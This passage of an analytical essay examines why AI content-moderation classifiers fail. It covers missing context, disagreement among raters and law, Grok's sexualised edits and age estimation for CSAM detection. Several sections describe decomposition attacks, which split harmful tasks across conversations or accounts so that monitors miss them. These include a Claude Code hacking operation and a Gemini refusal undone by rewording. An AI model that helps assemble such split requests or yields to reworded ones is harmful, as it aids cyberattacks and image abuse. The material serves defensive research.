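*LLM Censorship* also describes a more practical problem, which is that people can combine acceptable answers into something unacceptable. For example, a malicious program may consist of several functions that each have everyday uses. Someone can request each function in a separate conversation and then put them together. A filter could judge every request and reply correctly and still not prevent someone from building the program.

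Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a user can assemble dangerous text from separate parts only if they already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. The alphabet can spell out any dangerous text, but a model that supplies it gives the user no new information. How much the parts help has to be worked out case by case.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested split-up attacks on computer hacking exercises. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a difficult set alone. It solved between 36.7% and 40% when it could delegate pieces to copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which never received the full task. A standard monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught these split-up attacks about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

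Attackers already use this method. Brown and colleagues cite an operation that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, in which attackers used its Claude Code software against about thirty targets worldwide. An outside program divided the operation into small tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic identified it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Fraud can work similarly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a chatbot to get remote jobs under false identities, asking for help with cover letters and interview questions as any applicant might.

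### Adding context to the input

Engineers could reply to the missing-fact argument that if *x* doesn't contain enough information, a company can add more, such as the conversation history, account details or proof of the user's identity.

Suppose the outfit service looks at account records. Accounts with a clean record sent 60 of the 100 requests, and 6 of those lacked consent. Accounts with earlier violations sent the other 40, and 24 of those lacked consent. If the service allows the first group and blocks the second, it wrongly allows 6 requests and wrongly blocks 16, making 22 mistakes instead of 30. But extra information reduces mistakes only if it changes a decision. If each group had sent 50 requests, with 10 lacking consent in one group and 20 in the other, most requests in both groups would have been acceptable, so the service would still have done best to allow everything and would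 have made the same 30 mistakes.

An investigator reviewing a whole account may also have hundreds of messages to examine, along with evidence of what happened afterwards, such as a disinformation campaign that used the generated text. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such reviews much easier than judging single requests. However, the reviews often come too late to stop the first harm.

Brown and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit in real time. Their monitor scores each request and groups it with similar ones from other accounts. If suspicious signals build up within a group, a language model examines the related conversations together. In a test with 100 times as much harmless traffic as attacks, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten times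 as much harmless traffic as attacks, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

That is a useful improvement, though about a third of the attacks still got through in the harder test. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem. It depends on the parts of an attack sharing something recognisable. It also requires the company to keep suspicious conversations and compare them across accounts, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

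Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the deciding fact can be missing even from an entire request history. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of code. One person may control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers may be working on unrelated projects. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, the company's records are too, and a filter that uses only those records must treat both cases the same way. Adding a summary or another classifier's score doesn't help, because the company would calculate it from the same records.

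To test this, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse when asked outright. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A defence could block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences they tested either broke one of these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

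In a simplified version with one harmless request for each of the 365 pieces of code, stopping every attack meant blocking one piece from each task, and with it 91 harmless requests, or about 25%. These cases were deliberately difficult, with a harmless user wanting exactly what an attacker wanted, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a filter would be wrong across all traffic.

Account history was more useful when regular users kept returning to recognisable accounts while attackers had to open new ones. A defence could then treat a new account as a warning sign, though this put honest newcomers at some disadvantage. That advantage disappeared when attackers could keep trying and learn from what the system blocked. Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs either independent evidence, such as a reliable way to link accounts to people, or a way to make new accounts hard or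 expensive to open.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system that refuses sensitive requests by default and unlocks a subject for users with the right verified credentials. An ID check might be enough for a moderately risky question about biology, while a more dangerous one would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that an ID check would cost under $2 per user, paid once. Even a badly designed system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries.

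Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, and a classifier would still have to recognise which requests are sensitive. The proposal would also link people's real names to their questions, which creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates could lose access, so Wybitul suggests manual approval for them, along with privacy safeguards. If the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, users gain an option and give up only some privacy. Asking for them on subjects that were previously open would put part of the burden of stopping attackers on honest users.

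Credentials also provide only some of the missing facts. A biosafety certificate is evidence that someone has been trained to handle dangerous material, but not of what they will do with an answer. In the outfit example, an ID check would identify the user who uploaded the photo, but the company needs to know what someone else agreed to. It could ask that person, but it would need their contact details and a way to confirm that the reply came from them. A company is unlikely to do this for every joke in a group chat. The person might also agree to a private joke but object when the picture appears at work.

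Some facts are unavailable to any company when it has to decide. OpenAI couldn't independently verify what the Russian-speaking group did with its code outside ChatGPT. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one provider's records may cover only part of it. A user who asks for a harmless picture today may not decide until next week to use it against someone.

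## The case that the boundary itself is not settled

In the outfit example, the right answer depended on whether the person in the photo had consented, which the classifier couldn't determine. But some moderation questions have no right answer. People who know every relevant fact about a picture can still disagree about whether a generator should make it, and so can courts and legislatures. Classifiers learn from human labels or follow a human policy, so on this view, some of their apparent mistakes are mismatches between one group's standard and another's.

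Disagreement about what to allow limits a classifier's accuracy in the same way that missing facts do. If 60 out of 100 people would allow a picture and 40 would forbid it, at least 40 of them will disagree with either verdict. Finding out whether somebody consented would settle a dispute about consent, but these two groups might still disagree about the picture even if they knew every fact about it.

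### Obscenity and drawn material

The US Supreme Court set out the American test for obscenity in *Miller v. California* in 1973. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
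- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The obscenity test is hard to turn into a label for a single generated image. Jurors may apply their own community's standards instead of a national standard, so the same picture could be obscene in one state and legal in another. The test also applies to the whole work, and the picture might be one panel of a graphic novel. Even if a company gave its classifier the entire novel, the label would still be a guess about what a jury in a particular place would decide.

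Countries also disagree about sexual drawings of children that involve no real child. Canada's child pornography law covers purely fictional material. In the United States, such drawings are generally illegal only if they are obscene, which courts usually decide using the *Miller* test. Judgments can also change within a country. New Zealand's censors banned a Japanese animated series in 2004, then passed it uncut in 2021 for viewers aged 16 and over. In Poland, prosecutors charged a painter over pictures of priests abusing children. An art historian told the court that the pictures were art. The court considered them pornographic but acquitted him because he had meant to condemn the abuse.

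A company can avoid most of these differences by banning all such material everywhere, which makes its policy stricter than the law in some countries. It still has to decide which characters count as children, since many of these laws depend on how old a character appears to be.

### Consent and nudification tools

Laws on intimate images depend mainly on consent. In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the US Congress made it a crime to publish a "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For a picture of an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

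- the person did not consent to its publication
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- whoever published it meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

Consent is a matter of fact, although a classifier rarely has access to it. Two people who know everything about a fake picture of a politician could still disagree about whether it is of public concern, because that is a matter of judgment. The harm may also come only after publication, so nobody can know when the picture is generated whether all four conditions will hold.

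The Act bans publishing these pictures but not the tools that make them. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. By September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this duty, was inviting the public to report platforms that failed to comply, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). A platform is not liable for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, so it has good reason to remove doubtful pictures without deciding whether they are lawful.

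Every state has some protection against sharing intimate images without consent, but many states' laws don't cover images made with AI, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (*Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*). Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology, which produces fake nude pictures of real people. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Grok and nudification apps, argued on Techdirt that the ban's breadth made it "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

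The European Union also regulates the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU ban depends on consent to making the image, whereas the American offence depends on consent to publishing it. So someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never shows it to anyone hasn't committed the American publishing offence, but the EU ban covers systems that generate such images.

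Companies can keep a general-purpose image generator on the EU market if it has adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The standard for adequate safeguards is less clear. When the ban took effect, the European Commission's guidelines were still a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

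In January 2026 the British government said that a law against creating non-consensual intimate images with AI would come into force within days, and announced plans to ban nudification tools. On 6 November that year it became a crime in England and Wales to possess or distribute pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government To Ban Porn Showing Choking and Depicting Incest Starting November* (2026). If a company had labelled images according to English law in October, some of its labels could have been wrong a few weeks later.

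### How much raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) measured disagreement about chatbot safety using 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most datasets have three to five raters per item, but here 104 people in the United States each judged every conversation, after the researchers had excluded 19 others for careless work. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

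In-house safety experts had also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. A classifier that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would therefore have matched the crowd's majority label only 66% of the time.

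This doesn't mean that a third of all safety judgments are matters of opinion. The conversations were far more provocative than ordinary chat, and the experts, who wrote the guidelines for raters, may have noticed violations that the crowd missed. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless answers and badly designed questions.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did something similar for generated images. They took 1,000 prompts and the resulting pictures from a public challenge to make generators produce harmful images. Their 637 raters came from 30 groups, each a different combination of gender, age and ethnicity. The raters scored harm on a five-point scale, and each picture received about 30 ratings. Agreement was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is low, but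 the researchers had deliberately favoured pictures on which trained raters were already split, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

The differences between groups were fairly small. When asked how harmful they personally found a picture, women gave a higher score than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Much of the disagreement seems to have been between individuals within the same group, so a company couldn't remove it by adopting one group's standard.

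Rastogi and colleagues then compared three existing ways of judging the same pictures: a majority vote of raters trained in a safety policy, and two guard models for images, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three agreed that 51% of the pictures were safe and 9% were unsafe, and they split on the other 40% or so. They agreed that 307 of the 450 pictures involving bias, such as stereotypes of a religion, were safe. Yet they most often missed pictures that the diverse raters found harmful in this same category. Agreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a standard or a blind spot. The researchers couldn't tell which, partly because they didn't know who the trained raters were.

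### What a majority vote discards

Developers usually combine several raters' answers into one label by majority vote. If 60 raters would allow a picture and 40 would forbid it, it gets the same "acceptable" label as a picture that all 100 would allow. A classifier trained on these labels learns to give both pictures a low score.

If the developer trains on the individual votes instead, the classifier can learn to score the disputed picture at 0.4 and the undisputed one near 0. The company can then set the threshold at 0.3 to protect the minority who object, or at 0.5 to follow the majority. People would still disagree about the picture, but the company could see that they did. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, describes majority voting as a source of discrimination and discusses training on the full range of votes as an alternative.

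In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that majority voting can leave out minority views, and cited a finding that feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. *Jury Learning* (2022) points out that a model trained on individual votes can still end up with the majority's view, because predicting the largest group's opinions reduces its training error the most. The paper's approach lets whoever uses the classifier choose the make-up of a simulated jury, so they have to decide openly whose opinions count.

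Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, estimated how much it matters whose judgments are used, based on 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. For the same comments, the probability of wanting removal was 0.33 among women and 0.30 among men. Among racial groups, it was highest for Asian raters, at 0.39. Women did not find the comments more toxic than men did, so at least some of the disagreement was about what to do with a comment, and more information about the comment would not have removed it.

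Chen and Lee then simulated moderation teams of 20, with one randomly chosen member deciding on each comment. Moderation removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived when men made up 10% of the team, but 12% when men made up 90%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users received as much protection as other users only when about 40% of the team was lesbian, gay or bisexual. A team that mirrored the population would therefore have protected them less than other users.

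The simulation doesn't reproduce any real platform, and the raters gave their own opinions instead of applying a written policy. The simulation is most relevant to classifiers that learn from crowd labels. With a safety reasoning model, much of the crowd's influence goes instead to the usually much smaller group of people who write the policy.

### Removing a hijab

In a small test of how chatbots treat religious clothing, published on 1 October 2026, a Guardian reporter asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). Gemini refused at first but complied when the reporter reworded the request. Claude, which can't edit images, replied that it would not have done it anyway. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also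 removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

ChatGPT and Grok both refused to edit out a woman's dress. ChatGPT said that removing a head covering alters only what someone wears on their head, whereas removing the dress would leave the body bare. It later acknowledged that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". A chatbot's account of its own refusal is not good evidence of how its filters work, but the results fit a policy that protects people from nudity and treats hair as part of their appearance.

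The Guardian ran the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the National Rally party, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been edited to remove her hijab and long dress. It isn't known who edited it or with what software. Many women who wear a hijab would consider such a picture a serious exposure, though other viewers would see only a change of clothes. The EU ban probably wouldn't apply to a picture that exposed only her hair, since hair is not usually considered an intimate part.

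Neither of the other two explanations accounts well for the difference between the hijab and the dress. The systems could evidently recognise both garments, and they weren't missing any information about consent, because the woman in the picture didn't exist. A filter that applied a rule against nudity perfectly would have produced the same results. Gemini's behaviour looks more like an ordinary mistake, since it refused an edit and then made much the same one when the request was reworded. However, the test included too few requests to show how often any of these systems would behave the same way.

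### Three million images from Grok

In late December 2025, xAI let users of the social network X edit any posted image with Grok in one click. Many used it to put women in bikinis or underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

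The Center, which campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made and posted to X in that period. An AI tool with an F1 score of 95% classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. To find images of children, researchers used AI to pick out candidates and then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, or 0.5% of the sample. The published estimates are these two shares multiplied by the total number of images.

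A random sample of this size leaves little room for chance. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points for all sexualised images, or roughly 31,000 images either way. For images of children it is about 0.1 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins don't include mistakes by the AI tool or by the people checking the images. The count of children may be too low because it leaves out any the AI missed and any whose age was unclear.

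The Center's definition of sexualised content matters more than its sampling. It counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. An ordinary picture of an adult in swimwear at the beach would count, although many companies would allow it. The researchers didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, so they couldn't tell how many people had consented, how many pictures were already sexualised before the edit, or how many showed nobody real. The 3 million figure is an estimate of how much sexualised content Grok produced, and how many of those images were abusive is unknown.

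Most of the adult images seem to have resulted from xAI's choices about policy and product, rather than from a classifier failing to enforce xAI's own policy. Sexualised images made up 65% of the feature's output, which is hard to explain as a filter missing the occasional difficult case. xAI also launched one-click editing of other people's photos and kept it open to everyone until 9 January, when it began to restrict the feature. The technology to block much of this content evidently existed, since other chatbots refused requests very like those that Grok accepted from Reuters reporters that month, and Willner needed only about an hour to build a classifier for requests of this kind.

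The images of children are stronger evidence of error. X said at the time that it removed illegal content, including CSAM, and suspended the accounts responsible, so any such image that Grok made was a failure by the company's own standard. But the Center's count also includes images of children in swimwear, some of which may have been legal. Without xAI's internal rules, thresholds and logs, nobody outside the company can say how many of the 23,000 images its filters were meant to block but missed.

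Lawmakers have since disagreed about where to draw the line for the same kinds of picture. In April 2026 Canadian members of parliament amended a bill to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" intimate images. They voted down a proposal to also cover images of people in sexualised or humiliating contexts, such as wearing transparent swimwear or covered in blood and bruises.

### Whether the disagreement stays at the edges

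Someone who trusts classifiers can accept all this and still think it matters little in practice. Most requests are nowhere near a disputed boundary. For those that are, a company can choose a rule, and outsiders can judge the classifier by how well it applies that rule.

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) provides some support for the first point. It reports a survey of 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, who were asked about 66 kinds of harmful post, including how large a fine each deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. People in different countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest kinds and least about those in between. However, the sexualisation of minors had one of the two largest gaps in ranking, with 45 places between the countries that ranked it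 highest and lowest. A low rank doesn't mean that people found it acceptable, and each country's average came from only about 100 answers. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that people agree about a subject because it is serious.

How much people disagree also depends on the subject. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found that American Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech to censor but wrongly believe they disagree. Misinformation divides them much more. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, the probability of wanting a false headline removed was 0.69 among Democrats and 0.34 among Republicans.

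People can also disagree with a classifier when its score is high. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) tested Perspective, a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. Even among comments that scored 0.9 or more, participants disagreed with the classifier in half the cases. Some of those cases were probably mistakes by an older classifier, so the figure doesn't measure moral disagreement alone.

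The second point, that a company can choose a rule, is stronger. People can often apply a carefully drafted rule consistently, as with the CoPE policies, even if they dislike it. A company could forbid the removal of religious clothing from any picture of a person. Current classifiers could probably apply that rule well, and ChatGPT's removal of the hijab would be a clear error under it. The same rule would stop a woman from making that edit to her own photograph and a film-maker from making it to a character's costume, so the company would have to decide whether the protection justified those restrictions.

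Outsiders can judge a company by its rule only if the rule is public and specific. A rule like "no harmful edits" would not settle the hijab dispute. A company that operates in several countries also can't match all their laws with a single rule. It can apply the strictest law everywhere and refuse pictures that are legal in most places. Or it can vary the rule by country, but then it needs to know where the user is and perhaps where the picture will end up.

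## Whether a person's age can be judged from an image

Companies that run image generators disagree much less about sexual images of children than about head coverings or swimwear. But enforcing a ban on sexual images of children requires judging whether the person shown is a child, often from the picture alone. That judgement is hardest near the age of 18, and it works differently for a real teenager in a photograph than for a person who never existed.

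### Real, apparent and stated age

A person's real age is the time since their birth, and their apparent age is how old they look to a viewer. A caption, profile or prompt may add a stated age. All three can differ, as when a photograph shows a 17-year-old who looks 21 and the caption gives her age as 19. The classifier can't check her real age because it doesn't have her birth certificate.

A person invented by an image generator has no real age. The prompt may ask for a 25-year-old woman, but the woman in the image may not look 25. If she looks 15 to nearly everyone who sees the image, no fact about her could prove them wrong.

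The person in an edited photograph has a real age, unlike a person invented by an image generator. Someone who uploads a picture of a 16-year-old classmate and asks for a new version is asking for a picture of a real 16-year-old, however old she looks before or after the edit, but the system may not have her age. A system that also invents people has a second problem, because an invented woman's age can be judged only from her appearance and any statement about her age in the text.

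A cautious company can use the lower of the stated and apparent ages. It would then block a sexual image if the text describes a child, or if the picture appears to show one even though the text says the person is an adult. The company would also block images of some adults who look young and whose stated age is true.

### Appearance in US and UK law

American law gives a limited role to whether a person in an image looks like a minor. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that merely appear to show a minor. The ban could have covered films in which adults play teenagers and computer-made pictures produced without involving a child. Congress responded in 2003 with the narrower PROTECT Act, which covers a computer-generated image only if it looks real enough that an ordinary person would conclude it shows an actual minor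 in sexually explicit conduct. Drawings, cartoons and paintings fall outside this definition and are instead judged under obscenity law.

A person's real age still matters in American cases. Defendants can defend against several of the federal charges by proving that everyone shown was a real adult when the picture was made, or that nobody used an actual minor to make it. The second defence isn't available for a picture altered to show an identifiable minor. An adult also counts as an identifiable minor if somebody used a childhood photograph of them to make the picture.

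The law in England and Wales relies more on the viewer's impression. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs. A pseudo-photograph counts as showing a child if the predominant impression it gives is of someone under 18, even if some physical features are those of an adult. For a real photograph, the court decides from all the evidence whether the person was under 18. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Land* that jurors can judge this without an expert. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 applies the impression test to drawings and other images that don't look like photographs, if they are pornographic and obscene. The English offence that took effect in November 2026 covers pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16, so proof that a performer is 30 does not defeat the charge.

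For a realistic picture of an invented person, the test in both legal systems is therefore roughly what a viewer would conclude about the person's age, and a classifier that estimates apparent age measures something close to that. For a photograph of a real person, the classifier is only estimating an actual age that someone else may be able to look up.

### Clothing, setting and body shape as proxies

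A classifier learns to estimate age from labelled pictures, and training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the labels. If the children in those pictures tend to wear certain clothes or appear in certain places, the classifier can learn to use those clothes and places as evidence of youth. It can use body shape in the same way. Such features are proxies for age, meaning that they tend to vary with age but are not age itself.

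Suppose some feature of the setting occurs in 80% of pictures of children and 10% of pictures of adults. These figures are invented. A classifier that relied on this feature alone, given 100 pictures of children and 900 of adults, would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 80 | 20 |
| Adults | 90 | 810 |

The feature that the classifier uses as a proxy for age is much more common among children, yet more than half of the pictures it flags show adults, and it misses 20 of every 100 pictures of children. The classifier's results can also get worse without any change to it. In a country where the feature occurs in only 50% of pictures of children, the classifier will miss 50 of every 100.

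Body shape can lead a classifier to mistake adults for children and children for adults, because adults vary in size and build and children mature at different ages. The classifier is more likely to flag adults who resemble the younger people in its training data and to miss children who don't.

Real classifiers combine many features, which helps most when the features fail on different pictures. Clothing and setting often change together, so using both may add little beyond using one. Developers can reduce a classifier's reliance on such proxies by training it on ordinary, lawful pictures in which people of the same age appear in varied clothes and places. They can't eliminate proxies entirely, because even a face is only indirect evidence of age, and two people born on the same day may look several years apart.

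### Accuracy in the NIST tests

The best public evidence on how well software estimates age from faces comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards institute. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photos and compares the estimates with people's actual ages. The main measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the mistakes in years:

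MAE = average of |estimated age − real age|

An estimate two years too high and another two years too low both count as errors of two years, so they don't cancel out.

In 2014, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 4.3 years on a database of 6 million images, and 67% of its estimates were within five years of the person's real age. NIST invited new entries in September 2023 and tested six algorithms. Their performance varied widely, and NIST's Kayee Hanaoka, who co-wrote the study, said all of them had room for improvement. By October 2024, the company Idemia had the lowest average error, at 2.759 years on application photos and 2.746 on photos from border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Each figure is the average of 26 results, one for each sex at each of 13 ages.

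Progress since then looks gradual. In February 2026 an algorithm from the company ROC had an MAE of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In the May 2026 results, the newest algorithms had smaller average errors and smaller gaps between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. One developer, Innovatrics, reduced its error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

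NIST also tests Challenge 25, a rule British shops use for alcohol sales. Customers have to be 18, but anyone who looks under 25 has to show identification. Dermalog's algorithm wrongly passed the smallest share of people who were too young, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. NIST calls this mistake a false positive because passing the check is the positive result. For a content filter, the same mistake would be a missed violation. Onfido's algorithm wrongly turned away 6.0% of the women and 12.8% of the men who were old enough to pass, a mistake called a false negative.

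These figures probably overstate how accurately any system that moderates generated images can judge age. NIST got its photographs from American border and immigration agencies and the FBI, and the sets include application photos and mugshots, which usually show a whole face from the front. A generated picture may show a face from the side, in shadow or in an artistic style. An invented person also has no real age to measure error against, so a developer could only compare the software's estimate with the ages that viewers give.

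### Choosing an age cut-off

An average error of about three years matters little if the person is 6 or 60. Near 18, it can change the result. Suppose an algorithm's estimates are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, which means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 3 years of the real age. For a person of real age *a* and a cut-off *c*, the chance that the algorithm puts them below the cut-off is:

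chance of being judged under *c* = Φ((c − a) / 3)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 16-year-old and a cut-off of 18, the value in brackets is 2/3, and Φ(2/3) is about 0.75. The algorithm therefore blocks about 75% of 16-year-olds and passes the other 25% as adults.

| | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 21 | Cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-year-olds passed as adults | 25% | 5% | 0.1% |
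| 17-year-olds passed as adults | 37% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 20-year-olds blocked | 25% | 63% | 95% |
| 25-year-olds blocked | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 21 stops most of the 16-year-olds who would otherwise pass, but it also blocks about 63% of 20-year-olds. A company that considers a missed child far worse than a blocked adult would still choose 21 or 25. A wrongly blocked adult could show identification if the company offered that option, but an invented person has no identification.

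The assumed standard deviation of 3 years is slightly optimistic. For a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 3 years corresponds to a mean absolute error of 2.4 years. Idemia's mean absolute error is about 2.75 years, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. At that level, 28% of 16-year-olds would pass a cut-off of 18. A cut-off of 21 would reduce that to 7%, but would also block 61% of 20-year-olds.

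Real errors may not follow a bell curve either. Even if everyone under age in the Challenge 25 test had been 17, only 0.4% of them would have passed if errors followed a bell curve with a spread of 3 years. The best algorithm let 1.7% pass, so it must have had a wider spread, a tendency to guess too high, or more very large errors than a bell curve allows.

A more accurate algorithm would block far fewer young adults. If the spread fell to 1.5 years, a company could lower the cut-off from 21 to 18.5 and still pass only 5% of 16-year-olds. It would then block 16% of 20-year-olds instead of 63%. But the share of 17-year-olds who passed would rise from 9% to 16%, because the new cut-off is closer to their age.

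Better accuracy helps least for people close to the cut-off age. Even if age estimates had a spread of only six months, far better than anything in the NIST results, 43% of people one month short of 18 would be judged 18 or older. That month can determine whether a photograph is legal, though it makes almost no visible difference to a face.

### Two designs for finding new CSAM

Hash matching can't find new CSAM, so companies need another method. One approach combines a nudity detector with an age estimator and flags a picture if it appears to be sexual and to show someone under 18. Stable Diffusion's safety checker used a crude version of this by being stricter about sexual content in pictures that resembled depictions of children.

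The combined design lets developers train each part on lawful pictures. They can test the age estimator on ordinary photographs of people whose ages they know, and the nudity detector on adult material. If a flag is wrong, a reviewer can see which part made the mistake.

However, the errors of the two parts add up. If the nudity detector catches 95% of sexual pictures, the age estimator recognises 85% of children, and the two fail independently, the combination catches about 81% of sexual pictures of children. On a site for adult content, the nudity detector flags nearly every picture, so the result depends almost entirely on the age estimate. With the 3-year spread and a cut-off of 18, the system would wrongly flag about 2,500 of every 10,000 pictures of 20-year-olds.

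Nudity is also an unreliable sign of abuse. A family photograph of a naked toddler in the bath is usually innocent, while a sexualised picture of a clothed child may be abusive. A classifier could score both age and nudity correctly in either case and still misjudge whether the image is abusive.

The other approach is to train a single classifier on both confirmed CSAM and other pictures, so that it can learn from the whole picture, including what makes an image abusive apart from nudity. Hive's *CSAM Detection API Reference* describes a classifier that turns an image or video into a list of numbers and uses them to produce three scores, for CSAM, pornography and everything else. In one example, the scores are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

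This design still involves a judgement about age, though a less visible one. If a picture scored 0.45 for CSAM, 0.45 for pornography and 0.10 for everything else, the scores would indicate that it was probably sexual, but not whether it showed a child. A company that looked only at the CSAM score might confuse this picture with one that was less clearly sexual.

Very few organisations can build or test such a classifier, because possessing the training material is a crime in most places. The classifier also learns from the cases that investigators found, which may not represent all abuse. If they found fewer images of some groups of children, or mostly found images from a few countries, the classifier could be worse at recognising children from the underrepresented groups or countries. A combined system can have similar gaps, but researchers can test for them using lawful photographs.

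Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to find new CSAM, none of them well documented. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* says this lack of information has halted a number of child-safety programmes in the European Union. Some tools also leave the final decision to people. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, Google's classifier gives each picture a priority for review, with higher priority for pictures that are more likely to be abusive.

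### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier. According to ROOST, it is the first model card for any classifier of this kind. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works. This one covers the classifier's categories, training data, test results and known limitations.

The classifier belongs to the second design. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate it on restricted material from past cases. Newsroom America reports that, besides its main signal for CSAM, the classifier has a signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which no other widely available tool had offered. This second signal could help investigators decide whether there may be a child to find, and in the United States it could affect which charge prosecutors bring. OpenAI also uses internal signals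 for severe subcategories of abuse.

The model card covers how OpenAI dealt with duplicates in the data. Copies of the same image circulate widely, and if some were in the training data and others in the test data, a high score might only show that the classifier recognised images it was trained on.

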